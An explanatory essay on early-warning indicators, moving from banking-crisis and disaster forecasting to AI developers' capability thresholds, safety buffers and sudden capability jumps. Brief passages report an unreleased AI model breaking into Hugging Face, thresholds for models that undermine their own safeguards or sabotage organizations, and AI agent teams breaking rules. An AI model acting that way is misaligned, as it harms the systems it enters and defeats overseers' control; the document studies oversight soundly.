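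Each indicator is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all of them are average, z is −2.77 and the probability of a crisis is about 6 percent. If the four shown here are each one standard deviation from average in the dangerous direction, the probability rises to about a third, and at two standard deviations it reaches 80 percent. The best alarm threshold is a probability of 11 percent, so an alarm doesn't mean that a crisis is likely.

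The team re-estimated the model for each quarter from mid-2005 to the end of 2016, using only outcomes known by that quarter. The results for all countries together were as follows.

| | Quarters five to 12 before a crisis | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 35 |
| No alarm | 15 | 206 |

The model flagged 75 percent of the quarters before a crisis and gave a false alarm in 15 percent of the quiet ones. A central bank using it would have had good reason to worry before 2007. However, the 60 pre-crisis quarters belong to at most nine crises, most of them part of the same global event. Pre-crisis quarters also made up a fifth of the test period, twice their usual share, so a larger share of the alarms was correct than one should normally expect. When fitted to the full 46 years, the model gave 119 correct alarms and 297 false ones.

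The choice of indicators mattered a great deal. Beutel and colleagues score each model by its relative usefulness, which is 1 for perfect warnings and 0 for always or never raising the alarm. A model using only credit and asset prices scored 0.37 in the real-time test, and one using all ten indicators scored 0.61. A model using only general economic statistics, such as growth and inflation, scored −0.24, so a central bank would have done better without it.

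The team also tried four machine-learning methods on the same ten indicators.

| Method | Usefulness on the data it was fitted to | Usefulness in the real-time test |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, described past crises almost perfectly but was no use for predicting new ones. Flexible methods can fit coincidences in the 22 crises as easily as the causes. An almost perfect fit is itself suspicious, because chance partly determines when crises begin. Beutel and colleagues cite a simulated economy in which even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have missed about a third of the crises. They do not rule out that machine learning could do better with more data or a different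 design.

More data on banks might also help the logit model, but the team left out banks' balance sheets because the records were too short. The team also left out crises that came entirely from abroad, because a model built on each country's own statistics could not predict them.

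## Rare events, false alarms and ignored warnings

More than two-thirds of the alarms that the Bundesbank's model gave over 46 years were false. Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare, so this record doesn't mean the model is bad. Acting on the alarms can still be right, depending on the action's downsides and how much harm it could prevent.

### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

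Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of a banking crisis each year. This is close to the European record. *Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) counts 15 systemic banking crises in 15 countries between 1976 and 2014, or about one per country in 39 years. Suppose also that an indicator gives a warning in 80 percent of crisis years and in 20 percent of quiet years.

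In 10,000 country-years there will be about 200 crises, and the indicator will warn of 160 of them. It will also warn in 1,960 of the 9,800 quiet years, so only 160 of its 2,120 warnings, or 7.5 percent, are correct. People can easily confuse the 80 percent chance of a warning before a crisis with the 7.5 percent chance of a crisis after a warning. The indicator is still informative, because a warning raises the estimated risk from 2 to 7.5 percent and no warning lowers it to 0.5 percent.

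When events are even rarer, a very accurate test may still produce mostly false alarms. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* considers a test that correctly clears 99.9 percent of uninfected donations. It would give about 13,900 false alarms a year. Even with an attack every year, only 3.7 infected donations a year would test positive, so about one positive result in 3,800 would be real.

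The obvious remedy is to raise the alarm level. The table shows how this affects the banking indicator's performance, assuming its values follow two bell curves of equal width, one for crisis years and one for quiet years.

| Alarm level | False alarms | Crises with a warning | Crises missed | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,960 | 160 | 40 | 7.5% |
| Medium | 490 | 103 | 97 | 17% |
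| High | 98 | 52 | 148 | 35% |

At the highest level, the indicator misses almost three-quarters of the crises, and about two in three warnings are still false. US tornado forecasters have faced the same trade-off. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, cutting false alarms led to more missed storms and less time to take shelter.

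### When to act on a warning

A simple rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the event given the warning, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and C is the cost of acting. If the action works only half the time, L is half of the full loss.

After a warning at the low alarm level, p is 7.5 percent, so acting makes sense if L is more than about 13 times C. Without a warning, p is 0.5 percent, and acting makes sense only if L is more than 197 times C. The indicator affects the decision only when L is between 13 and 197 times C. If L is smaller, the government should ignore the warning, and if L is larger, it should act every year, warning or not. *From trends to optimized forecasts* describes the extreme case, an action that costs nothing and so needs no warning.

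The next table gives the total cost over 10,000 country-years if each action costs 1 and always prevents the loss.

| Policy | Each crisis costs 10 | Each crisis costs 50 | Each crisis costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Act on warnings at the high level | 1,630 | 7,550 | 148,150 |
| Act on warnings at the medium level | 1,563 | 5,443 | 97,593 |
| Act on warnings at the low level | 2,520 | 4,120 | 42,120 |
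| Act every year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The best alarm level falls as the loss grows, although the indicator is the same throughout.

Irreversible losses are large partly because they continue for a long time. Suppose a fishery earns 5 a year, and closing it for a season to protect the lake costs 1. If the lake would recover from a collapse in two years, the loss is 10, and closing is worthwhile even with almost nine false alarms for every correct one. If hysteresis would keep the lake murky for 20 years, the loss is 100 but a false alarm still costs 1, so closing is worthwhile even with almost 99 false alarms for every correct one. The argument is weaker when the precaution is also hard to undo.

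Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, applied this reasoning to real volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. The average loss from a missed eruption is then $4 million, equal to the cost of eight false alarms. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimated that acting on a machine-learning forecast could have reduced losses by about 90 percent, despite 40 false alarms. That estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes the authorities would have closed the mountain at every alarm.

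They might not have, because the costs and benefits of a warning often fall on different people. At Whakaari, closures cost tour operators money but benefit the visitors who would have been on the island. The benefits may also take decades to appear. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, two minor eruptions in 14 years hurt nobody, and by the end the simulated cost of acting on the forecasts had exceeded the cost of never acting.

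An official who serves for five years under the 2 percent risk has a 90 percent chance of never facing a crisis, but can expect about one false alarm, so ignoring warnings will usually look like good judgment. Anyone who can overrule an alarm faces the same temptation to ignore it, and people at OpenAI overruled one in June 2026.

### Whether the warning leaves enough time

*From trends to optimized forecasts*, published in October 2026, subtracts from the lead time both the time needed to reach a decision and the time before the action takes effect. Suppose a central bank learns of a likely crisis eight quarters ahead. If it takes three quarters to decide and banks take four to raise more capital, there is one quarter to spare. If the decision takes five quarters, the capital arrives too late.

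A late warning may still help people prepare for an event they can no longer prevent. But if they act too late or too weakly, they may bear the burden of acting and still suffer the harm from the transition.

The best alarm level therefore depends on who is using the warning. A depositor who can move money in a day can wait for strong evidence, while a regulator who needs two years to respond has to act on weaker evidence. The paper suggests a "dashboard" of warnings for users with different needs. It also argues that every forecast should include a time horizon, so that people can check it.

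### Testing only on collapses

All of these calculations depend on an indicator's false alarm rate, which researchers cannot measure by testing the indicator only on systems that collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares such tests to a criminal case that reached the California Supreme Court in 1968. A mathematics instructor had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The court reversed the conviction because several people in a city of millions might match, and most of them would be innocent.

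Boettiger and Hastings simulated random collapses of populations that recover from small declines but die out if they fall below a threshold. They selected 266 populations that had collapsed. In the 500 readings before each collapse, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise than in the simulations as a whole. A population that reaches the threshold by chance does so through a quick series of declines, so its last readings are far from the average and similar to one another. If these readings fill enough of the sliding window, both indicators rise even though no tipping point is approaching.

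Warning indicators need to be tested on systems that survived as well as on those that collapsed, as the beehive data from Proverbio and colleagues show. With the 20-minute readings and the alarm level that best separated the two groups, a steady fall in average temperature set off an alarm in all five colonies that collapsed and all five that survived. Similarly, the rise in price variability that *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found before market crashes occurred seven times without a crash.

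### Finding a signal in the data preparation

Analysts can also create a signal by accident when they prepare the data. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 simple patterns of growth and decay, none of which could have a critical transition. They added two kinds of noise and left the trends in the data. In 11 of the 22 cases they examined, standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose clearly.

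One of their patterns shows why. Reading i is (i/10,000)² plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the first window of 500 readings, the curve is almost flat, so the standard deviation of the readings is 0.01 and their autocorrelation is close to zero. In the last window, the curve climbs by almost 0.1, which alone raises the standard deviation to 0.03 and the autocorrelation to about 0.89.

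Jäger and Füllsack tried three methods of subtracting the trend, and each removed every false signal. They did not test whether the methods would also remove real signals. An analyst who has to choose a method can also keep trying different ones until a signal appears. Boettiger and colleagues note that the result can also depend on the length of the window, the filter and how the readings are grouped. If each of 20 combinations of these choices had an independent 5 percent chance of producing a false signal, the chance of at least one would be 64 percent. Real combinations overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5 percent.

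The safest approach is to fix these choices before looking at the results. Analysts can also run the same procedure on artificial records that have the same short-term correlations as the real record but no approaching tipping point. If the artificial records often produce an equally strong signal, the real signal is weak evidence of danger.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A correct warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the crisis. Suppose the government responds to every warning at the low alarm level and prevents half of the crises it was warned about. Then 80 of the 160 correct warnings appear in the record as false alarms. The share of warnings that seem correct falls from 7.5 to 3.8 percent, and the indicator seems to have caught 67 percent of crises instead of 80. If the government prevented all 160, the record would contain 2,120 false alarms and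 40 missed events, so the indicator would look worthless.

A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the event. Volcano forecasts avoid this problem, because evacuating people does not stop an eruption. Where the response can prevent the event, a fairer test would include similar cases in which nobody acted on the same warning. Without such cases, forecasters can excuse any false alarm by saying that their warning prevented a crisis. That excuse is plausible only if someone acted early and strongly enough to have prevented one.

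### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

If false alarms also make people less likely to respond next time, each one does more harm than the decision rule assumes. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that operators who experience many false alarms can respond more slowly or less often, and that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per intensive-care patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and says that more than 80 percent of alarms require no action.

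US tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence outside the workplace, because about three-quarters are false alarms and the share varies by area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. It also concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

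Deaths are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. In their model, a county false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action. Almost two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. The actual rate did not significantly predict their ratings, so it is unclear whether false alarms caused the weaker response or whether these counties differed in some other way.

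*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Experiments with drivers have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warning sounds once these included false alarms, even when the sounds were fairly reliable. However, it cites simulator studies in which the rate of false alarms made little difference.

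The effect seems real in some settings, but its size is uncertain, and it does not always justify a higher alarm level. Suppose false alarms reduce the share of people who respond from 80 to 60 percent. Each warning then prevents a quarter less harm, so the event must be a third more likely to justify one. If the full loss is 100 times the cost of a warning, the required probability rises from 1.25 to 1.67 percent, still far below the 7.5 percent in the banking example.

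Forecasters can also reduce the number of separate alerts without making the indicator less sensitive. Ardid and colleagues simulated a system for Whakaari that keeps a warning in force until the estimated risk has stayed low for five days, so brief fluctuations do not set off new alerts. A warning would have been in force on 118 of 1,645 days, including the period before the fatal eruption of December 2019.

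## How capability thresholds work in AI safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Volcanologists can check an alarm level against past eruptions, but the disasters AI developers are concerned with have not happened yet, so they set their thresholds using scenarios.

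In their safety frameworks, AI companies commonly promise that if a model has capability X, they will have safeguards Y in place, and that they will delay the model until then if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*). By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and 16 companies had said they would write one.

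### One tripwire from threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks is a good example of a tripwire.

A capability threshold starts with a threat scenario, such as someone acting alone who uses a model to break into military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own, and causes a catastrophe. OpenAI tracks a danger this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Requiring that a danger be measurable is practical but leaves gaps. For instance, OpenAI has no threshold for a model's ability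 to undermine its own safeguards. It lists this ability as a subject for research, although the ability could make every other safeguard less reliable.

The framework then defines the capability that would make the scenario possible. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when told only the goal. The High threshold is lower and covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or otherwise make attacks much easier to scale up. Neither definition contains a number, so two careful people could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

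Nobody can test this capability directly by having a model attack real power stations, so the company needs a proxy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document covering its legal obligations, describes tests with score levels fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. For example, a model that can't find a simple flaw in a small program is very unlikely to be able to break into a bank, but finding the flaw is much weaker evidence that it could.

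Easy tests therefore become less useful as models improve. Karnofsky suggests also designing a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes, no practical test can provide reassurance, and Karnofsky thinks the company should assume that the model may well have the dangerous ability. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so their main everyday use may be to check that cheaper tests measure the right thing.

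The alarm level for a test should be below the capability threshold, because a model can improve between tests. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its framework critical capability levels, and pairs them with early warning tests that have a lower "alert threshold".

People then have to interpret the test results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgment, so the group does not have to follow the test scores mechanically. The company reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This approach leads to more false alarms but fewer missed events.

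Finally, a model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, since a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level. Under its framework, it was to "halt further development" until it had. The question became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

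### How far below the threshold to set the alarm

Suppose a capability doubles every d months and the developer tests for it every k months. Between two tests it grows by a factor of

2^(k/d)

If capability doubles every four months and the tests are six months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model that scores just under the alarm level today could therefore be 2.8 times as capable at the next test. To catch it before it crosses the threshold, the developer has to set the alarm no higher than 1/2.8, or about 35 percent, of the threshold. The table gives the highest safe alarm level for other cases, as a percentage of the threshold.

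| Time between tests | Capability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 3 months | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |

These figures hold only if safeguards are ready when the alarm sounds. If the safeguards take another three months to build, the capability can grow for nine months before they are in place, and with a doubling time of four months the alarm has to be set at 21 percent. Preparing safeguards in advance can therefore help as much as testing more often.

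Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer of this kind, measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in method. A revision in October 2024 dropped the sixfold figure and required a full assessment after every fourfold increase, which a sixfold buffer would have covered with a factor of 1.5 to spare. According to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and the company could not predict with confidence how large a buffer a model had. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

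The calculation assumes that capability grows smoothly. Suppose a model is at 34 percent of the threshold, just under an alarm level of 35. If its capability keeps doubling every four months, it will be at 96 percent when the next test triggers the alarm six months later. If one training run instead makes it ten times as capable, it will be at 340 percent. Testing during the run would help only if the jump took longer than the interval between tests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its safety argument. The next section covers whether such jumps happen.

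The buffer can also fail without a jump, if growth speeds up. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research includes the case in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A capability that used to double every four months would then double about every 24 days. In six months it would grow about 180-fold, and the developer would have to test every five weeks to keep the old buffer. The other tripwires therefore depend on the one for automated research, because once it is crossed, their scheduled tests are too infrequent. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap suggests that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research.

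A more basic difficulty is that the formula needs a quantity that can double, such as the number of flaws a model finds in a fixed set of programs. "Many hardened real-world critical systems" is not a quantity of this kind, so nobody can say what 35 percent of it would be. A developer can set a buffer on its proxy test, but whether that buffer also covers the capability itself depends on how closely test scores track the capability.

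### Anthropic's change of course

The frameworks differ most in what companies promise to do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's original policy was strict. It committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with two lists. In the latest revision, version 3.4 from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out for each threshold what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone because, it argues, risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety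 research on the most advanced models.

The argument has some force, but its conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing its models, and any of its rivals could use it too. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it would delay until it matched them. If the race is close and one competitor is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the people running the company at the time.

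Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, so OpenAI's Critical threshold for them has no direct counterpart. The same model could therefore set off a tripwire at one company and not at the other, because only one of them has that tripwire.

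The threshold for automated research shows how hard capability thresholds are to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as otherwise expected, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue at the same pace. But research would by then depend heavily on AI, and progress could accelerate quickly if the other factors stopped slowing it down. The company had already revised this definition in April, and it revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. Revisions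 can improve the definitions, but they make it difficult to compare results from one year to the next.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, the framework still contained the instruction to halt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the announcement came after the preliminary finding about Astra and after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company needed a broader approach covering monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any of their most advanced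 reinforcement learning runs.

Under the 2025 framework, a developer puts safeguards in place after testing a model and finding a dangerous capability. If documentation has to come first, the start of a training run triggers the safeguards instead, whatever the tests have shown so far.

OpenAI's promises also depend partly on its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Before that, it had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk.

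Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* began in 2024 with capability levels, including one for models that significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. A September 2025 revision added a level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal framework calls its approach in this area exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

### Promises, goals and laws

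No law tells these companies where to put their thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the means to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. The European Union's AI Act is also binding. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign the code agree to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and leave a safety margin.

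The legal documents sometimes differ from the better-known voluntary ones. OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose highest level for cyberattacks repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical definition almost word for word. But the *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to development, while the legal document's safeguards section commits OpenAI only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. OpenAI could therefore drop the halt without changing the document it wrote for the regulator. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate document.

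| What the company has written | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | *Frontier Governance Framework* | Californian law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework |
| OpenAI will halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | *Preparedness Framework* | Voluntary, and under revision |
| Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Voluntary commitment |
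| Anthropic will delay a model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot show that risk is contained | *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Voluntary and conditional |
| Anthropic will reach specific safety research targets | *Frontier Safety Roadmap* | Public goal |
| Developers should make a strong case that their models will not enable catastrophes | *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Recommendation to the industry |

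A public goal can still have an effect. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined by January 1, 2027. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October. Outsiders could have seen if Anthropic had failed, which they could not do with a promise to take appropriate measures.

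### Should the threshold be a capability or a risk?

The main argument for capability thresholds is that they help companies prepare. Some safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a well-funded attacker, take years to develop. Karnofsky argues that agreeing in advance on the capability that requires them gives a company time to build them, without slowing down models that don't need them. He reserves tripwires for dangers that are expensive to guard against and could do very large damage. He looks for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe that does more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of one that does more than $10 billion. If a safeguard is cheap, the company should adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

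This already mixes capability with risk, and a company could go further and state the tolerable risk directly. Suppose it decides that its model may cause at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years of use. The model has 100 million users, and each year one in ten million of them tries to build a weapon with its help, which makes ten attempts a year. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the risk is about 10 percent a year. To bring that down to the limit of 0.01 percent, the safeguards have to stop 99.9 percent of the attempts. If the company instead gives the model to only 1,000 people, who are no more dangerous than the average user, the risk is one in a million a year, which is within the limit without further safeguards.

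The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone cannot distinguish them. The risk calculation can, but it requires numbers that nobody has. If one user in a million makes an attempt instead of one in ten million, the risk is ten times as high, and the company could not tell until someone succeeded.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. This seems right for now, since a test can measure something about a model, while the number of would-be attackers is largely guesswork. The approach would also make companies explain where their thresholds come from,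 which Karnofsky notes the early frameworks did not do.

AI companies also have to share the tolerable risk among themselves. If five companies each allow themselves one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the public faces about one in 2,000 years. A company may also argue that its model adds little to the risk that other models already pose. Each of a dozen companies could say this truthfully while their combined risk kept growing. Anthropic allows itself such arguments, but in its policy it promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, and requires approval from its board and an independent trust if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

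### Does a threshold imply too much confidence?

A model that has not crossed a threshold can seem safer than the evidence shows. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a version of this objection. Concluding from a test that a model is safe requires several assumptions: that the developer has thought of the serious threats, that a model which fails the test lacks the dangerous ability, and that the testers elicited the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. If a company were 90 percent sure of each of the three, and they were independent, it could be only 73 percent sure of the conclusion.

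In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic also acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

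Karnofsky responds to critics of rough thresholds that companies are not waiting for better science before they build larger models, so they shouldn't wait for it before committing to safeguards. A company that held out for thorough research might have no thresholds for years. This is a good reason to have rough thresholds, but it does not make a negative evaluation result any more reliable. Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators require developers to state and defend their assumptions, and halt development if the defense is inadequate. OpenAI moves partway toward this by treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, although the company still decides what evidence is enough to rule it out.

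The frameworks also do poorly when outsiders compare them with risk management in other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. The most common gaps included numerical limits on tolerable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development. The scores rate what companies have written, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which made the company's promise to pause conditional on what its competitors do.

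## Whether AI capabilities and behaviour change in jumps

A safety buffer works only if a capability grows slowly enough for the next test to catch it. It is hard to say whether capabilities grow that slowly, partly because people use the word "jump" for different things. A test score can rise suddenly while the ability behind it improves steadily. A network can switch to a new way of solving a problem partway through training. A finished model can quickly improve when someone gives it better tools or trains it further. A team of AI agents can start breaking a rule that most of them would follow alone.

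### Ten steps in a row

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes how accuracy on arithmetic, translation and other tasks rose in something like a step, rather than smoothly with size. Wei's group called such abilities emergent, meaning that they could not have been extrapolated from the performance of smaller models.

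In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0% |
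| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

As success per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, success on the ten-step task rises from 11 to 35 to 60 percent. On the 100-step task, success stays below 1 percent over the same range, then reaches 37 percent at 0.99, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer and his coauthors rescored the results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth improvement, although they accepted that some jumps might be real. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites later work in which sharp jumps remained even with continuous measures.

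A pass-or-fail test discards early warning that a developer could use. A model with a success rate of 0.6 per step finishes a ten-step task about once in 165 attempts, so a tester who runs it 50 times will probably see no successes. Grading each step would show that the model already gets more than half of them right.

The jump can still be dangerous, even if the model improved smoothly. A bank robber who completes nine of the ten steps steals nothing, so if a model helps with all ten, the harm depends on whether the robber finishes the whole task. A rise from 11 to 60 percent in the chance of finishing therefore makes the model more dangerous. The danger also comes sooner if attackers can try again without alerting anyone. At 11 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 68 percent.

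Average success per step can mislead too, if one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model succeeds 99 percent of the time at nine steps and 20 percent at the tenth. Its average is 91 percent, which suggests a 39 percent chance of finishing all ten, but the true figure is 18 percent. If the next model raises the hard step to 90 percent, the average rises only from 91 to 98 percent, while the chance of finishing jumps from 18 to 82 percent. To anticipate that jump, a developer would have to know which step is holding the model back.

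### When a network changes its method

Rescoring does not explain every jump. Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which works like a clock, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The networks soon memorized the examples in their training data but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, they suddenly began to answer the new ones correctly, a change researchers call grokking.

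The two valleys from the study of lakes have a fairly exact counterpart in grokking. According to Hong and Hong, the physicists Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived a theory of grokking for a two-layer network in which one valley corresponds to memorizing the examples and the other to learning the rule. More training, or more pressure to keep the network simple, makes the rule-learning valley the more stable of the two. The theory also produces hysteresis, but it describes a tiny network learning a single rule. For deep learning in general, a review by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues treats "phase transition" as a metaphor.

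Language models go through a similar change when they form induction heads. Suppose a story mentions Inspector Bramble on its first page. When the word "Inspector" appears again, a model with an induction head predicts "Bramble". The induction head relies on a previous-token head, which labels each word with the word before it, so that "Bramble" carries the label "Inspector". The induction head then searches for a word labelled "Inspector" and copies it.

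Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in 2022. As Kendiukhov reports, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Before the change, earlier text raised the probability these models gave to the right next token by a factor of less than 1.2 (less than 0.15 nats). Afterwards, the factor was about 1.5 (about 0.4 nats).

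Since the induction head needs the previous-token head, the previous-token head can serve as a warning indicator for the induction head. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on networks small enough to train dozens of them on one graphics card. In the main runs, 30 networks with two layers each learned an artificial language, with settings that differed only in the random seed. Another 15 networks could not develop the ability, ten because their language contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. These blocked runs let Howe count false alarms.

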